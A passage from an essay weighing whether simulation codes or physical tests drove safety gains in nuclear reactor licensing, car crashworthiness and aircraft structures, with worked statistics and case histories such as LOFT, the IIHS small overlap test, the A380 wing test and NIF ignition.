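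The hearings had been about the largest possible break, and research money then went to the same problem. Before 1979, Bennett, Tong and Murley wrote in *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States* that loss-of-coolant accidents were one of some 47 kinds of starting event in safety reports, but received most of the attention in the NRC's programme. Concentrating on large breaks seemed sensible, because a design that could survive the worst break ought to survive a lesser one.

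In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant through a small opening, and much of the core melted. A small leak drains the system slowly, so the operators' actions can decide the outcome. Engineers had focused their codes and tests on large breaks. The NRC reviewed its priorities and concluded that large breaks seemed well understood, but that small ones could involve processes that researchers had not studied adequately.

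On 31 May, nine weeks after the accident, LOFT's operators ran a test with a relief valve stuck open. They ran six more small-break tests over the next two years. Building the facility had taken most of two decades, but once it existed, researchers could use it to study a new question within weeks.

### The 1988 rule

By the mid-1980s the NRC had spent more than $700 million over ten years on emergency cooling research. The staff paper that Minners reviewed estimated that total spending, including that of other agencies, industry and foreign researchers, was more than $1.5 billion. It argued that the results justified relaxing the 1974 rule, because unnecessary limits on power were costing several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year. Minners supported the change but thought the economic analysis might not be strictly correct. He also saw a "fatal flaw" in the draft's failure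 to specify how cautious the new calculations had to be.

The NRC published the new rule in the Federal Register (1988). Plant owners could keep using Appendix K, or they could calculate the accident as realistically as possible. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1988) noted that the limits of 2,200°F and 17% oxidation would stay. The rule changed how owners could show that a plant met them. Owners who chose the realistic calculation had to compare the code with relevant experiments, estimate the uncertainty in both the code and its inputs, and show that the plant would very probably stay within the limits.

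The commission admitted that the method for estimating uncertainty was "new and untried", apart from one use by General Electric. Some reviewers doubted that anyone could demonstrate it for an entire large-break accident. Twelve years later, according to the NRC, most evaluations still followed Appendix K. Owners whose plants already met the limits with pessimistic assumptions had little reason to pay for a better calculation.

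### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic calculation has many uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the friction between steam and water, and the temperature of the emergency water. Trying three values for each of 20 inputs in every combination would take about 3.5 billion runs. Analysts now often use a method that needs far fewer runs and is based on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

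Analysts give each input a range of plausible values and say how likely each value is. They then draw a value for every input at random, run the code, and record the highest cladding temperature. They repeat this with new values to find a temperature that at least 95% of all such runs would stay below.

Let T be the temperature that exactly 95% of runs stay below. The chance that n independent runs all stay below T is 0.95 to the power n, which is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.048 for 59. After 59 runs, the analysts can therefore be more than 95% confident that at least one run has reached T. If the hottest of the 59 is below 2,200°F, the plant passes.

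The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough for 20 inputs or for 200. Analysts need 124 runs to cover temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together with the same confidence.

The 95% describes the code's predictions, and it applies to a real reactor only if the code and the chosen ranges are right. If a code in 1970 had assumed that emergency water always reached the core, all 59 runs would have contained the same error, and even the hottest would have been falsely reassuring. Analysts get the ranges largely from experiments, and they also need experiments to discover what the code leaves out.

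### Whether tests or codes set the pace

People who think simulation deserves more credit can reasonably reply that the experiments depended on codes. The NRC history describes the early codes as essential for designing LOFT, since engineers had to calculate which processes mattered before they could build a small reactor that reproduced them. Engineers also needed codes to prove anything about full-size plants, because a temperature measured in LOFT isn't the temperature to expect in a reactor with about 50 times the volume. They calculated both temperatures and checked that the same processes governed the accidents in both reactors to about the same degree.

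This reply shows that simulation made the proof possible, but not that it made the proof quick. The makers' codes had become much more detailed by 1970, but regulators did not accept realistic calculations as a general alternative until 1988, after the large tests. In between, the NRC relied on pessimistic assumptions.

The third view still needs two qualifications. First, the experiments took longer than they had to. Much of LOFT's delay came from management, changes of plan and a preference for breeder reactors. After the hearings, the NRC spent an average of $70 million a year on emergency cooling alone, about three times what its predecessor had spent on all safety research for ordinary reactors, although inflation accounts for part of the rise. Second, the experiments were not always the slowest part. In 1981 a review group found that analysis of LOFT's results was lagging behind the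 tests, so faster or better analysis would have helped by then.

The other qualification is that the industry did not wait for the experiments. By 1978 the United States had dozens of operating reactors, all licensed on calculations that no large nuclear test had checked. Regulators recognised by 1966 that a melting core might breach the containment building, and they reversed the usual order by making emergency cooling routine before anyone had proved that it worked. For large breaks, the proof came between the first nuclear test in LOFT, 12 years after regulators recognised the hazard, and the 1988 rule, 22 years after. The tests mostly showed that the pessimistic calculations had been safe, but the regulators could not have known that when they issued the licences.

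### Faster licensing since 2025

The United States has tried to approve reactors faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. He also called for a quicker route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested, which gives developers a reason to build a test reactor first. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, where LOFT once stood, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to help draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants submit.

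Drafting and review take a lot of time, so these changes may shorten licensing considerably. AI could also speed up the calculations. A neural network trained on a code's results could replace 59 slow runs with thousands of fast ones, although it would reproduce the code's errors. But several of the new designs will need new measurements, which neither a deadline nor a faster calculation can supply. These designs use helium, molten salt or liquid metal as a coolant, so the $1.5 billion of research on steam and water covers little of what their codes have to predict.

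## Whether simulation or other causes made cars and aircraft safer

Major reactor accidents are too rare to show whether better simulation codes made power stations safer. Cars and airliners have crashed often enough for statisticians to measure how much safer they became. It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement would have happened without simulation, because all the big manufacturers adopted it, leaving none that designed without it for comparison.

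If simulation made cars and aircraft safe sooner, there may be signs of it in the record. Deaths might have started to fall faster once manufacturers adopted it, but deaths also depend on drivers, roads and the economy. Manufacturers might have dealt with new hazards more quickly than before, but a manufacturer may also respond quickly because its customers have started to care. Manufacturers might also have proved their remedies earlier, but the date of a proof depends partly on when an authority agrees to accept it.

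### Which technologies saved lives in cars

The fullest accounting for cars is *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), from the road safety agency NHTSA. It estimates that vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012.

Kahane estimated the number of lives saved by working backwards from actual deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in cars with airbags. Earlier studies had found that airbags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so without them there would have been 381 ÷ 0.747 = 510. Three-point belts cut the risk by 42%, so removing them too gives 510 ÷ 0.58 = 879. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut it by another 12.1%, and replacing them with rigid ones brings the deaths to 1,000. The three technologies therefore saved 619 people for every 381 who died. Kahane repeated this for every type of crash and every year, and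 divided the total number of lives saved as follows.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 7% |
| Safer instrument panels and interior padding | 34,477 | 6% |
| Side protection, including side airbags | 32,288 | 5% |
| Everything else | 52,041 | 8% |

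Crash codes played no part in saving most of these lives. Some cars came with optional lap belts from 1956, the new steering columns and door locks date from the 1960s, and three-point belts from the 1970s. Belts, columns and locks account for 74% of the total, and carmakers had all three before the first simulation of a whole-car crash in 1986.

The technologies that spread mostly after that date are airbags, later interior padding, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. They account for about 19% of the total, even counting everything in the rows for interiors and side protection. Newer technologies have had less time to save lives, but even in 2012 alone their share was only about 26%. Simulation may also have helped engineers improve seat belts, for instance by helping them tune the devices that tighten a belt in a crash and then let it out slightly.

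The larger problem is that Kahane counted mainly named devices. Kahane did not separately list changes such as making a car body fold in a better order, so the estimate leaves out much of what engineers use crash codes for. The estimate is also hypothetical. Kahane points out that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

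### Why deaths fell after the mid-1980s

Kahane calculated how dangerous the average vehicle on the road would have been each year if drivers, roads and medicine had stayed the same. With 1955 set at 100, the risk fell to 87 by 1983, then roughly halved to 44 by 2012. The decline sped up almost exactly when German carmakers were running their first full simulations, so a simple comparison of the years before and after crash simulation software would make simulation look very effective.

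The timing is a coincidence, at least at the start. The index counts belt use as part of the vehicle, and between 1984 and 1988 American states passed laws requiring people to wear the belts already fitted to their cars. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. Cars designed with the help of the 1986 simulations can have contributed almost nothing to this rise, because a new design takes years to go on sale and longer to replace the old cars on the road.

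Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, tried to isolate the effect of design in *The effects of vehicle redesign on the risk of driver death* (Farmer and Lund, 2015). They looked at models that had not changed from one year to the next, so any change in their drivers' death rate had to come from ageing vehicles, roads or behaviour. This let them estimate how many drivers would have died if the whole fleet had stayed as it was in 1985. They found that changes in vehicles prevented 7,700 driver deaths in 2012.

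Cars did not generally become safer than the 1984 models until model year 1996, SUVs until 1998 and pickups until 2002. So new cars in America protected their drivers no better, on the whole, for about a decade after the Volkswagen Polo simulation. Safety then improved quickly, and the risk in a 2009 car was 51% below the 1994 peak.

This delay could be the time simulation took to go from a first demonstration to daily use, but frontal airbags were also spreading through new cars in the same years, and the IIHS began publishing crash ratings in 1995. Farmer and Lund mention regulation, consumer tests and changes in the kinds of vehicle people bought, but their method can't separate the effects of these from one another or from the effect of better design tools.

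Even a small acceleration would have mattered. If simulation brought all these design changes forward by one year, then without it the total number of drivers saved would have lagged by a year, and by the end of 2012 it would have been lower by the 7,700 saved that year. Nobody has shown how large the acceleration was, or whether there was any, and a one-year shift would be very hard to see in the death rates.

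### Two crash tests, 17 years apart

Crash-test ratings provide evidence closer to an experiment. The IIHS introduced a frontal crash test in 1995, when crash simulation software was still fairly new, and a harder one in 2012, when every large manufacturer relied on such software. If simulation helps carmakers respond to a new hazard, their ratings should have improved faster after the second test was introduced.

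In the moderate overlap test of 1995, 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. The barrier's aluminium honeycomb face crushes like another car. The small overlap test uses the same speed but a rigid barrier and only 25% of the width, to imitate a car whose front corner hits a tree or a pole. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that this test is harder because the parts meant to crumple are mostly in the middle half of the car's front. A small overlap crash misses them, so the force goes into the wheel and suspension and can push the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

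Half or more of the vehicles tested in 1995 and 1996 were rated marginal or poor, the two lowest ratings. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Crash Tests are Good Predictor of what will Happen to Occupants* (2004) reports that virtually all those tested in 2002 and 2003 were rated good. That improvement took seven or eight years. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% poor when the small overlap test began, and that virtually all were rated good by early 2023. Manufacturers may have reached that level some years before 2023, so they could have responded to this test faster or slower than to the first.

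IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) says that carmakers were improving crashworthiness about three times faster than in the mid-1990s. The figures come from IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which counted the rated vehicles on American roads.

| Test | Good ratings in first year | Good ratings in 2018 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
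| Moderate overlap (1995) | 39% | 83% | 1.9 points |
| Small overlap (2012) | 8% | 45% | 6.2 points |

This comparison makes progress in the 1990s look too slow because the older test's average covers 23 years. In many of those years, nearly every new car already passed, so the share could rise only as people scrapped old ones. If the share had risen from 39% to 80% in the first ten years and then to 83% over the rest, the average would still be 1.9 points a year, but the first decade's average would have been 4.1 points a year.

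HLDI's *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019) also contains a better comparison. Nine years after the IIHS began to test roof strength in 2009, 38% of all registered vehicles had a good rating. Good ratings in the moderate overlap test took about 17 years to reach a similar share. Manufacturers do seem to have responded faster to the roof test, but simulation is only one possible cause. The government also tightened its roof standard in 2009, although the new minimum was well below what a good rating required. HLDI's Matt Moore credits marketing, since manufacturers had learned that ratings sell cars. It is probably also easier to strengthen a roof against a slowly descending plate than to redesign the front of a car.

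Scores on the moderate overlap test support the same conclusion. Car models redesigned shortly before 1995 did no better than older designs, although crash simulation software had improved a great deal in the meantime. Scores rose only among models redesigned after the ratings began.

### Crashes that nobody had been scoring

The first small overlap results came out in August 2012, 26 years after the Polo calculation. Claims Journal (2012) lists 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, of which two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The BMW 3 series and Volkswagen CC were marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were poor. The makers of all four cars had taken part in the joint German project that helped create crash simulation.

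These companies could have simulated the test at any time in the previous two decades, by moving the barrier in a model they already had and running it overnight. Adrian Lund, then president of the IIHS, said that most carmakers designed their vehicles "to ace" the existing tests, while small overlap crashes had gone unaddressed. According to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings*, Volvo had run physical tests of this kind since the late 1980s, and its S60 had the strongest structure of the 11. The ratings don't show whether the other companies simulated the crash and decided that a stronger structure wasn't worth the cost and weight, or never tried it. The hazard was serious either way, since small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly hurt drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings.

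Carmakers then fixed what the institute measured. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. The institute also crashed seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. Two other models looked the same on both sides but were much weaker on the passenger's side, perhaps because the makers had used thicker or stronger metal only on the driver's side.

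The institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side so they could improve more vehicles quickly. Still, this is close to the trimming Petroski feared from computers. The IIHS also ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Its engineers weren't surprised, because other countries run that test on right-hand-drive cars, so a model sold around the world has to pass on both sides.

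The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and most vehicles now do well there too. In 2022 it added a dummy in the back seat to the moderate overlap test, which nearly every car had been passing for years. *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs’ Lagging Rear Passenger Protection* reports that only two of 15 small SUVs protected the rear passenger well enough for a good rating.

A company with a crash code can simulate any crash it likes, yet each time the improvement came after somebody outside the company had chosen a crash and published the results. This supports the view that simulation speeds up finding remedies more than discovering hazards. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, credit the ratings with saving 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, about half of them through the original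 moderate overlap test. They compared death rates in vehicles with and without good ratings, and mostly did not adjust for differences between drivers. They were also evaluating their own employer's programme, so the figure may be too high. Manufacturers used crash codes to earn those ratings, which makes it hard to divide the lives saved between the ratings and simulation. The ratings gave manufacturers more reason to improve their cars, and the codes presumably helped them do it sooner.

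### What made flying safer

Airline safety has improved even more. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that the risk of dying on a flight fell by a factor of 39, from 1 in 350,000 boardings (1968–1977) to 1 in 13.7 million (2018–2022). Specialists usually credit a combination of causes, and calculation played a very different role in each.

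| Cause | What prompted it | Part played by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Frequent failures of piston engines | Small when airlines made the switch, around 1960 |
| Ground proximity warnings | Crews flying sound aircraft into hills | Small; later versions use a stored map of the terrain |
| Collision warnings | Mid-air collisions | Large; engineers tested the logic on simulated near misses |
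| Wind shear detection | Crashes in sudden downdraughts near thunderstorms | Moderate; researchers modelled the storms |
| Better crew training | Accidents caused by crew errors | Large, through flight simulators |
| Inspections for metal fatigue | Break-ups in flight | Large, alongside tests of whole airframes |

Computational fluid dynamics barely appears in the table because its best-documented saving was in the search for wings with less drag. Flight simulators probably did more for safety. They use data from wind tunnels and flight tests to calculate how an aircraft responds to its controls, and they let pilots practise handling engine failures that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Collision warnings are a good example of using simulation to prove that a safety system works, because nobody could stage thousands of near misses with real airliners.

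Accidents still came first in most of these cases. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked. The designers had calculated the stresses but underestimated the peaks near the corners of openings in the cabin. Engineers with a fine finite element mesh might have caught the problem, but they would still have needed tests to learn how many flights the metal could survive.

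### Downer's argument from experience

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, gives simulation much less credit. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that no combination of tests and calculations could have established how reliable airliners are. He argues that manufacturers know this because they have changed their designs slowly and their aircraft have flown for an enormous number of hours.

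The argument starts from the standard that regulators set. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If it happens exactly that often, the chance of flying T hours without seeing it is

e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000,000).

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once per billion hours on average, a manufacturer needs about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A system that failed once per billion hours would have about a 5% chance of running that long without failing. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would take around 3,400 years to log those hours.

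Engineers therefore have to rely on models and smaller tests. These simplify the real aircraft, and somebody has to judge which simplifications matter. Downer argues that some of those judgments will be wrong even when everyone does the job properly, and calls the resulting failures "rational accidents". A leading example is the Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost much of its cabin roof in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Many tiny cracks had joined up, and the roof tore open in a way the designers had not expected.

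In Downer's account, such surprises became rare because airlines fly similar aircraft for decades, investigators study each failure, and the next design keeps most of what worked. The battery fires on the Boeing 787 support this. Boeing had calculated that its new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two failed in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours and the expected number of failures was about 0.005.

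The best reply is that airliners have changed a great deal and become safer anyway. The Boeing 777 was Boeing's first airliner with computerised flight controls, and its wing was designed on a computer. It flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash. The 787 has a body and wings made largely of carbon fibre, and despite problems with its batteries it had no fatal crash for more than 13 years. Experience with older aircraft could help only if engineers knew where the new ones would behave the same way. They learned much of this by calculation, as Boeing did with the loads on longer variants.

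A long service record can also make a new version of an aircraft seem safer than it is. The 737 MAX was derived from an aircraft that had carried passengers since 1968, but Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Downer's view does not require every small change to be safe, but the case shows that similarity to an old design does not make a new one safe unless someone analyses the differences correctly.

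Downer is probably right that only time in service could show that failures are as rare as one in hundreds of millions of hours. An early estimate like the one for the 787's batteries can be wrong by a factor of several hundred. But Downer's account explains less well how manufacturers replaced so much of the airliner without making it less reliable. Calculation seems to have let them change more from one design to the next than experience alone would have allowed.

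### How long authorities took to accept each method

The remaining kind of evidence is the date at which somebody accepted a calculation as grounds for calling something safe.

| Method | First full calculation | Accepted as safety evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite element analysis | 1953, parts of a delta wing | Early 1960s, for the cracked Norfork Dam | About 10 |
| Reactor system code | 1966, a plant in three volumes | 1974 with pessimistic assumptions; 1988 with realistic ones | 8 or 22 |
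| Crash code | 1986, the Volkswagen Polo | 2026, for certain German approval tests | 40 |
| Computational fluid dynamics | Early 1980s, averaged flow in engine inlets | Partly, for variants of tested aircraft; not yet in general | Over 40 so far |

Methods were accepted in almost the reverse order of how well engineers could check them, because calculations were accepted soonest where nobody could ask for a full-scale test. Early acceptance is therefore a poor sign that a method deserves trust, and faster computers alone did not cause it.

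The table can't show whether simulation made anything safe sooner, because it includes no industry that didn't use simulation. Its dates also depend partly on which events are chosen. Counting from the simplified flow calculations of the early 1960s would add about 20 years to the last row, and one dam owner's decision is a much easier milestone to reach than a national rule.

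## How far a tested model can be trusted beyond its tests

Engineers mostly need a model to predict how a design or an accident that nobody has tested will behave, and they disagree about how much evidence its agreement with past tests provides. If that evidence is strong, a validated model can replace many later experiments; if not, each new design needs new tests, and faster computers save less time.

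### Measuring a model's error

ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer sets out the usual comparison, and *Validation Procedure for 3rd Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis* (2008) gives a simple version of it. An engineer starts by subtracting the measured value D from the simulated value S:

E = S − D.

Part of E is the model's own error, which comes from wrong or missing physics. The rest comes from approximations in solving the equations, from uncertain inputs and from the measurement. The engineer estimates a 95% range for each of these three and combines them:

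U = √(U(numerical)² + U(input)² + U(measurement)²).

The model's own error then lies between E − U and E + U with about 95% confidence. Squaring the uncertainties before adding them gives a smaller total than adding them directly, because independent errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

Suppose a code calculates that a metal part reaches 1,050 kelvin (K), and a thermometer on the real part reads 1,000 K. The uncertainties are 10 K for the numerical solution, 25 K for the inputs and 15 K for the thermometer. The difference between the two temperatures, E, is 50 K, and the combined uncertainty, U, is √(100 + 625 + 225), or about 31 K. The model's own error is therefore probably between 19 and 81 K. The model almost certainly overestimates the temperature, but this test can't show whether it does so by 20 K or 80 K.

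A less precise experiment makes the model look better. With a thermometer uncertain by 60 K, U would be 66 K, which is larger than E, and the engineer could no longer show that the model was wrong. A claim that a model "agrees within the uncertainty" therefore means little unless the uncertainty is small. The formula also fails if the errors aren't independent. For example, one faulty flow meter might affect both the code's inputs and the processing of the measurements. Its error would then largely cancel in E, but the formula would count it twice.

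The result of 50 ± 31 K holds only near the conditions of the test. Suppose the model runs hot because it leaves out some of the heat that the metal radiates. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so it is about five times as strong at 1,500 K as at 1,000 K. The model's error at 1,500 K would then probably be much larger than 50 K. If the error had another cause, it might stay the same or shrink, and a single comparison can't distinguish these cases. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories separate "traveling" uncertainties, which still affect the model's predictions in new conditions, from those that apply only to the test. In this example, the missing radiation would be a traveling uncertainty, while the thermometer's 15 K would apply only to the test.

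### The argument that nobody can validate a model

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system. Many of their examples were models of groundwater and rock, which American agencies wanted to use to show that nuclear waste would stay safely buried under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They objected to definitions of validation that required a model to represent the real system accurately, not just well enough for its intended use.

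Their first reason is that such models are open systems. A mathematical proof contains everything it depends on, but a groundwater model needs outside information about how easily water passes through each block of rock. The blocks can be kilometres wide, while the measurements usually come from much smaller volumes. Drilling enough holes to measure every block might change how the water flows.

They also pointed out that different models can fit the same data, and that two errors can cancel, as they did in the calibrated model of the aluminium bar. More data don't automatically solve this. Hydrologists often fit a model to half their measurements and test it on the other half. When the test fails, as it usually does, they adjust the model, so the second half becomes part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues called the resulting match "forced empirical adequacy".

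If a model is right, its predictions will match the measurements, but a wrong model's predictions can match them too. In the same way, someone who always stays at home when it rains may also be at home on a sunny day. Many varied matches make a model more likely to be right, but never certain to be.

This part of the argument is valid, but it applies equally to the claim that a bridge will hold today because it held yesterday, so it doesn't help anyone decide which models to trust. The record of groundwater models is stronger evidence. A 1992 review looked at five studies that compared calibrated models' predictions with what had happened years later, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, while others had not foreseen how conditions would change. In several cases the calibration records were too short to include the range of natural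 conditions.

Unlike hydrologists, engineers choose their materials, can measure the parts before assembling them, and can often test the finished product. Oreskes and colleagues thought their conclusion also held for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models, whose users often have none of these advantages.

### The engineers' answer

The dispute is partly about what "validation" means. Rykiel's *Testing ecological models* (1996) found that some modellers considered validation essential and others impossible. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) accepted much of the criticism of validation and concluded that "a simple declaration that a model is 'validated' cannot be justified". A proper statement of validation has to specify which quantity the model predicts, how accurately, and under what conditions.

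Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of this answer. If a waste model only has to be adequate for showing compliance with federal rules, somebody still has to ask whether the rules are adequate. The objection is fair, but it is a criticism of the people who set the rules, and better modelling can't answer it.

The council's committee illustrated the harder problem with an imaginary experiment. Researchers drop a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres and time them to within about a tenth of a second. They must then predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres, though they have never dropped a softball, or any ball from that height. A softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, which is encouraging, but its surface is different, and roughness affects drag.

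The same experiment shows why it matters whether a model contains the right physics. Without air resistance, the law of gravity gives fall times of 2.02, 2.86 and 3.50 seconds from 20, 40 and 60 metres. A straight line fitted to these points misses them by at most 0.07 seconds, so measurements with errors of about that size could hardly distinguish the line from the law.

| Height (metres) | Law of gravity (seconds) | Straight line (seconds) |
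|---|---|---|
| 50, inside the tested range | 3.19 | 3.16 |
| 100, outside it | 4.52 | 5.01 |

Inside the tested range, the wrong model is almost as good as the right one. At 100 metres, outside that range, it is wrong by half a second, or 11%, and nothing in the test data indicated the error. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a course for engineering students, teaches the same distinction by comparing a model's validated range with the conditions in which engineers intend to use it. The National Research Council's committee considered how to define mathematically how close the two must be an unsolved problem. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, also saw validation as the major bottleneck, though they thought engineers could verify their programs with a high degree of confidence.

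### Bending wings until they break

Aviation regulators use past experience to decide when analysis can replace tests. An airliner's structure must withstand its limit load, the largest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending, and one and a half times that load without failing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, manufacturers may use analysis to show this only for the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases they have to run tests.

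*Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, classifies structures as new, similar or derivative. A new structure normally needs tests up to the full load. If a manufacturer makes an aircraft heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps the same materials and layout, the old tests may be enough. Changing the spacing of a wing's ribs may require some new tests. For complex modern structures, the FAA considers finite element models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

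The Airbus A380 shows how a good model can still lead to a failed test. In February 2006 engineers bent the wings of a test airframe upwards until both cracked between the engines, at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, about 3% short of the target. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the finite element calculations had estimated the breaking point to within 3%. But Airbus had been saving weight, and HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, as saying the calculations had left the wing with "no margin at ultimate load".

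If a model's predictions are off by up to 3%, equally often in either direction, a wing designed to break at exactly 150% of limit load has an even chance of failing the test. One designed to break at 155% would pass even if the model were 3% too optimistic. Airbus strengthened the wings and did not repeat the test. Max Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that the European regulator had reviewed Airbus's analysis and approved its approach. Extrapolating was reasonable here because the analysis had to cover only the last few per cent of load and engineers had just compared it with a real break.

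The Boeing 787 had a more serious problem. In tests in May 2009, the ends of the stiffening rods bonded to the skin of its carbon-fibre wings began to peel away where the wings joined the body, at loads well below the required 150%. FlightGlobal reported that strain gauge readings had not matched the model. Boeing fitted reinforcements at 34 places, and the aircraft first flew in December, almost six months after the target date. The modified wing passed the 150% test in March 2010.

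Aerospace Testing International writes that Boeing attributed the damage to manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design. Either way, the finite element models had not predicted it. The damaged area was only a few square inches on each side, so a model could accurately predict how the whole wing would bend without predicting the damage. The material was also new for an airliner's wing, and carbon fibre layers can separate in a way that aluminium doesn't.

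Other wings have missed the target by more. Aviation Week's *Failures in Wing Design* reports that the test wing of the C-17, a military transport, broke at somewhere above 120% of limit load. Griffin's *Structural Testing of the Technology Integration Box Beam* describes a full-scale carbon-fibre wing section, built by Lockheed, that failed at 125%. Both fell roughly a sixth short. Wings that pass attract less attention. The Boeing 777's test wing broke at 154% in 1995, close to what its designers intended.

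Even the weakest of these wings broke above the highest load expected in service. The extra 50% is partly meant to cover calculation errors, and here it was enough. But manufacturers knew the size of those errors only because they kept load-testing real wings.

### Gas explosions at full size

Oil companies found much larger errors when they first tested computer models of explosions against full-size experiments. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Engineers needed to know how much pressure a gas explosion could put on a platform's walls, but their computer models were based mostly on smaller experiments. In the mid-1990s the industry paid for a series of explosions in a full-size copy of part of a platform at Spadeadam, in the north of England. Modelling teams submitted predictions without seeing the results.

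Many of the predictions were too low, some by a wide margin, probably because such explosions accelerate themselves. The flame pushes gas past pipes and equipment, which makes the gas turbulent. Turbulent gas burns faster, and the faster burning pushes the gas harder. In a larger space, the flame passes more obstacles and has longer to accelerate, so a small error in how much each row of pipes speeds it up compounds from row to row. If a model multiplies the flame speed at each row by a factor that is 10% too low, its predicted speed is 27% too low after three rows and 65% too low after ten.

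Modellers then revised their programs to fit the new measurements. The revised programs were more useful for platforms like the one tested, but another blind test required further experiments.

### Forecasting fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is a giant laser for producing nuclear fusion. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal container, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen about a millimetre wide. The aim was ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers.

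Supporters of the National Ignition Facility had good reasons for confidence. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a 2007 presentation, said that more than three decades of experiments on earlier lasers had built confidence in the simulation codes. Science News' *Ignition Failed* adds that the simulations drew on measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. In 2009 George Miller, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected ignition "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on". The laboratory planned to achieve it by September 2012.

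With ten months left in the NIF ignition campaign, Steven Koonin, who had reviewed the work for the government, said that the best shots had produced only 20% of the energy the simulation codes predicted. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* reports that modellers had already adjusted the simulations to make up for known deficiencies. A 2012 Department of Energy review raised the concern that the gap made the codes of limited use even for choosing the next experiments. The campaign ended that September without ignition.

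According to the American Institute of Physics, a later review by the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons work concluded that the codes were missing necessary physics and that managers had not appreciated this. The earlier lasers had delivered only a few per cent as much energy as the National Ignition Facility. Researchers poorly understood how the laser deposited energy in the container and how well the X-rays drove the fuel. Decades of low-energy experiments had agreed with the codes but had not tested how these processes would work at high energy.

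Estimates of the laser energy needed for fusion ignition have been wrong in both directions. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports that an early prediction for NIF was 1 megajoule (MJ), that estimates often rose several-fold within a few years, and that by July 2022 they were about 5 to 10 MJ, depending on the model. Five months later, NIF achieved ignition with 2.05 MJ. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023), a talk by scientists at the laboratory that runs NIF, gives the output as 3.15 MJ.

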